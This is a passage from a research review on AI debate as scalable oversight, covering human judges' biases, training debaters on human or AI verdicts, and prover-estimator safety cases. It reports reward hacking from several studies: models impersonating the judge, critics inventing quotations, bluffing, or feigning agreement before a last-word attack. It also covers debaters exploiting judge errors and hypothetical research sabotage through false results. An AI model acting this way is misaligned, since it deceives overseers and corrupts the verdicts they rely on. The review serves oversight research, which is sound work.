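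Whether to keep only confident verdicts depends on what the verdicts are for. A developer training a model can run more debates and discard most of the results, although each usable verdict then costs nearly four times as much. The clerk has only one bridge to decide about, and may have to refer the decision to someone else if the verdict isn't confident. An auditor who kept only confident verdicts would be measuring the model mainly on questions that people found easy.

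The filter also lets through confident mistakes. Among judges who reported at least 85% confidence, one verdict in four was still wrong. Overseers should record confidence before judges talk to each other, because discussion made these judges more confident without making them more accurate.

### Asking whether the same evidence would convince you the other way

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the best-known instruction for reducing biased judgement. As in the original death penalty experiment, students with strong views read mixed evidence. Telling some of them to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, made little difference. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Those students no longer favoured the study that agreed with them.

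In a debate, the opponent supplies the opposite case, but the judge can still hold it to a stricter standard than the case they favor. In the bridge example, a clerk who wants to keep the bus route would follow the instruction by asking whether they would accept an equally vague invoice as evidence *against* the route.

The instruction could make judges overcorrect. A surprising study sometimes deserves a lower rating, and treating surprising and expected results identically would ignore that. In a debate, this risk seems worth taking when the judge's prior is weak or partly wishful thinking.

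The evidence for the instruction comes from outside debate, and neither of the main experiments with opinionated debate judges tested it. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants read arguments for both answers, but that is different from checking one's own standards.

### Finding and training better judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters. Superforecasters, the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments, stayed accurate for years and improved further in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later.

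Debate experiments have used selected judges without really testing whether selection helps. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both selected their judges, but neither team compared them with unselected judges in the same debates. Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment also used selected judges, and the arguments still didn't help. A proper test would select judges on one set of debates and compare them with randomly chosen judges on another, preferably about a different subject.

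Judges need feedback to learn, so an overseer could train them on questions with known answers, then use them on questions without. It therefore matters whether their skill transfers between subjects. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to carry over to new fields, but that skill in evaluating arguments might transfer. Practice could also teach judges the wrong lesson. If the lying debaters in the practice debates happen to quote less, judges will learn to trust whoever quotes more, and a better liar will exploit this by quoting more.

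In a study that didn't involve debate, Shaw and Nave found that payment and immediate feedback together helped participants reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Feedback is the more likely cause, because Mercier and Sperber report that money alone generally does little to improve reasoning.

Teaching people the names of biases is probably not enough. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, judges who already knew about a bias were as likely as other judges to vote for the side that used it.

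### Checklists and concrete evidence

A checklist helps people who know what to do but sometimes forget. In surgery, Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals adopted one. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists, so the benefit may depend heavily on how people use them.

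Some judges in Michael and colleagues' study made mistakes because they ended the debate too early, so a useful checklist item would be whether the other debater has had a chance to answer the point that changed the judge's mind. Software could enforce this by keeping the debate open for another round. Judges might also check whether two documents rely on the same source, and whether they have read the lines around a quotation.

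The main debate experiments haven't compared judges with and without such a list. The closest evidence is discouraging. GPT-4's lists of research questions didn't help participants in Recchia and colleagues' study, though those participants had no opposing debater to help them find mistakes.

Telling judges to focus on concrete evidence has slightly more support from debate studies. Liu and colleagues' judges did better when they relied on physical evidence, and Khan and colleagues' AI judge did better with verified quotations alone. However, neither result shows that telling people to focus on such evidence would help them.

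A fairly simple experiment could test whether judges do better when they list the checkable evidence on each side before choosing an answer. Half the judges would make the list, and the other half would read the same debates without that step. Listing should help most when a document or quotation decides the question. It could make judgments worse when the true answer depends on a long chain of reasoning and the false one is supported by a striking quotation.

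## Training AI debaters on human verdicts

An experiment with human judges measures how often they pick the right answer in one particular set of debates. When a developer uses verdicts as rewards to train debaters, winning arguments become more common, including some that hardly appeared in the experiment. The accuracy measured in the experiment may therefore no longer hold after some training.

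Suppose judges are right in 85% of debates. In 5% of the debates, the false side uses one recognisable kind of argument, such as quoting an outdated engineering standard as though it still applied, and wins 70% of the time. Judges must then be right in about 88% of the other debates. Now suppose that each round of training changes how often the false side uses each kind of argument, in proportion to how often that kind wins, while the honest side stays the same.

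| Rounds of training | Debates with the outdated standard | Judges right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 85% |
| 1 | 23% | 74% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 91% | 35% |

If the judges' mistakes were spread evenly over all kinds of argument, their accuracy would stay at 85%, because no false argument would win more often than any other. A single experiment could easily fail to show whether the mistakes are spread evenly. Carro and colleagues' main human test had 92 debates. If the false side used the outdated standard in only 1% of debates, an experiment of that size would have a 40% chance of including no debate that used it.

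The example exaggerates the danger, because few tricks fit every question and the honest debater is learning too. When debaters choose which answer to defend, a debater gains from lying with this trick only if it beats an honest opponent more than half the time. The honest debater needs a reply that lowers the trick's win rate from 70% to below 50%. Whether such a reply exists depends partly on how much judges revise their beliefs after hearing a rebuttal.

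Voudouris shares the general concern that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The researchers had thought of the presentation tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* in advance, but training can also find tricks that nobody has thought of. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges, without any debate, reached high scores by learning to write adversarial outputs. Those outputs also did well on a public benchmark, so a good score on a separate test doesn't prove that a model has avoided such tricks.

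### An AI judge that learned from people

The closest published experiment to training debaters on human verdicts is in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael. The judge was an AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on the human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

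The debaters were copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, arguing about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The AI judge stated its confidence at the end of every branch. Training then made the more successful speech more likely, without using the correct answers at any stage.

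The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated existing debates. The AI judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the trained model (p < 10⁻⁶). *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier plan to train debaters by self-play, but Arnesen and colleagues report that that work produced no significant gain in accuracy.

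Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive without making the AI judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted fewer. When a second AI judge, GPT-4o, read the debates, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the first judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned what persuaded the first judge in particular.

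Refutation seemed to matter little. The AI judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read two consultants' cases side by side, even though the consultants hadn't seen each other's cases. Debates with one turn were as accurate as debates with two. Most of the benefit of debate came from comparing two cases. A judge that ignores refutations won't be much help against a trick that only a refutation can expose.

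The AI judge had also learned only from human verdicts on older debates, and nobody showed people the new ones. If training produced an argument unlike any in those older debates, the AI judge's verdict would be a guess about how people would react.

### Critics that help when nothing is hidden

In the story debates, the debaters could show the judge new information from a hidden text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the debaters' advantage was greater ability. The judges were weaker AI models, and the debaters had no training in debate. Debate helped with reading comprehension, as in earlier work, but its advantage on the other tasks was small or absent.

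*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026), looks at when debate does help on such tasks. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judges, again AI models, could see the whole problem and had to decide whether the solution was correct.

Adding the critic gave clearly better verdicts than letting the proposer argue alone in three of five model pairings, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell whether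 the critic's greater skill, the judge's checking or the models' general ability explains the difference.

In the successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its rejection rate for correct solutions about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting fewer wrong solutions more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning works, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

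This experiment didn't train the debaters either, and its critic could agree with the proposer, which makes it less adversarial than ordinary debate. In a discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers accept this point and say they want to test their method under optimisation pressure. Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated this pressure by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

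### Critics that learn to mislead

The first debate-training experiment that assigned roles but let the model choose its own solutions had mixed results. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose solutions to competition mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a weaker AI model as judge. With this judge, the proposer became more accurate than it did when trained without a critic, but each method had only one training run.

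In the longer version of the debate, the AI judge became much worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Sometimes the critic began by agreeing that a solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn. The rules encouraged this, because the critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected and always spoke last, so the proposer couldn't reply.

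The proposer kept improving because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem, so correct solutions only had to win more often than wrong ones. If a harsh judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn a reward four times as often. Someone relying on the judge's individual verdicts would find them nearly useless, but a proposer could learn from them. Errors do more harm to training when they favour wrong solutions in particular.

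In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported more success in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward without doing the task better, and RLAIF is training in which an AI model's verdicts provide the reward. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller AI model, Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

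In the debates, one copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The judge voted eight times. The first copy received a reward equal to the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The comparison condition had no critic.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

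With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and the model stayed close to its best accuracy of 74.7%. The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Staying near the best accuracy matters more than the critic's two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

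This result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. People are also more easily persuaded by messages with many claims, so a critic trained on human verdicts might learn to win by making more of them.

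The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when the prompt instructed it to confirm them, because only rejection earned a reward. The rewards could also override bad instructions. Models told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems properly, because that was an easier way to win.

The researchers also weakened the AI judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The critic then invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the first copy reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness, although its replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

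In one of their smaller tests, which bears directly on belief revision, they rewarded the critic for convincing the AI judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions when trained to do only that. The researchers suspect that the judge was stubborn or its feedback too noisy. With a stubborn judge, good and bad explanations earn nearly the same reward, so an honest debater has little to learn from.

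### Training with people as judges

No published experiment appears to have trained AI debaters on human verdicts. In Parrish and colleagues' studies, human writers earned bonuses for persuading human judges, but a few people adapting over some weeks can't try as many strategies as a model can during training.

Speed is the main obstacle to training debaters on human verdicts. Wells and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs a judge that can judge a great many debates quickly. They therefore expect developers to use an AI judge, perhaps adjusted to agree with people on a small set of transcripts.

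A small experiment with people still looks affordable. Judging the branching debates in Arnesen and colleagues' two rounds of training would take about 20,000 verdicts, or about 3,300 hours at ten minutes each. That is less than two years of full-time work for one person. Alternatively, a developer could train with an AI judge and regularly show some of the latest debates to people who have not seen earlier ones. If people's accuracy fell while the AI judge still seemed reliable, the developer would know that the debaters had learned an argument that misleads people.

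Mathematics is also a favourable subject for this research. The AI judge in the August experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, and it had no political identity or personal interest in the answers. In Carro and colleagues' debates, AI judges instructed to hold certain beliefs sometimes resisted correction, but they may not make the same mistakes as people who really hold those beliefs.

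### How much human error the safety case allows

Developers write a *safety case* to show, with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. In their sketch, the system learns honesty through debate, and training continues while the company uses it.

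One safety case for debate argues that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that its remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. The second step depends on the judge. People are too slow to judge the debates themselves, so an AI model predicts their verdicts. The argument therefore needs limits on the systematic errors in both people's judgments and the model's predictions of them.

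Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human verdicts to average out during training. They suggest measuring systematic errors with trial debates on questions whose answers are known, but accept that the results may not apply to other questions. They also don't know how low the error rate must be. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, and suggest giving judges better tools, choosing judges carefully, or letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

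The sketch covers only technical research, where its authors expect less bias, and excludes questions about values. It also assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. This assumption is sensible if the system might be dishonest only on the questions where judges fail, but it means that the company can use the system only where a few such errors would be tolerable.

### Replacing one verdict with many small ones

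The safety case relies on *prover-estimator debate*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one and indicates whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

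Suppose the prover says that a bridge is safe because ten inspections found no fault. Both debaters know that one of the ten reports is wrong, but neither knows which. In an ordinary debate, the honest side would have to find the wrong report. Here the estimator can give each report a 90% chance of being right and still say that they can't all be right. The prover will probably pick a sound report, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. Since the prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, the prover gains little by hiding the flaw.

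The method can accept a true claim only if the argument for it is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the smaller claims can't greatly change the conclusion. If each smaller answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where a low ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of studies. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the method rejects the claim to avoid accepting false ones.

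The proof treats human answers to the final questions as correct. Stability can limit the damage from human errors, but the limit grows with each level of division. If ρ is 4 and people are wrong about at most 1% of the smallest claims, then in the worst case 4% of conclusions are wrong after one level, 16% after two and 64% after three. A low error rate on small questions therefore isn't enough by itself to keep errors in the conclusions low.

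The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks as the number of levels increases. An honest prover can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and d = 3, while the final human judgement alone can change its reward by up to 1. Training would have to detect this small advantage among noisy verdicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small models this way with AI models checking the final claims, but the small models learned almost nothing and often couldn't divide a claim sensibly.

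Asking judges small questions could make belief revision easier. UK AISI describes scalable oversight in general as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which people's judgement is reliable. A clerk who is convinced that a bridge is safe may resist a long argument that it isn't, but probably has no prior opinion about which pier an invoice names. A clerk who doesn't know which answer would close the bus route also has less opportunity for wishful thinking. The rules of the debate then combine the answers, so the clerk never has to give up the belief that the bridge is safe.

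When a claim is divided into small questions, the same bias can affect all of them. Suppose a conclusion depends on the majority of a clerk's nine judgements. If the clerk gets each one right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the conclusion is right 98% of the time. If all nine questions involve a document format that the clerk trusts too readily, and the clerk gets each one right only 40% of the time, the conclusion is right 27% of the time. The prover also chooses how to divide the claim, so training can favour divisions that produce questions the clerk tends to get wrong.

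Dividing an argument into parts can also hide mistakes. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different parts. A judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to reveal the change. The liar in Barnes and colleagues' iceberg debate used the same kind of ambiguity.

Overseers can find out which small questions trained debaters ask judges, and measure how often judges get them wrong. One suggestion in the discussion under *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions. This would reveal mistakes that more work can correct, but not a misconception that the experts share.
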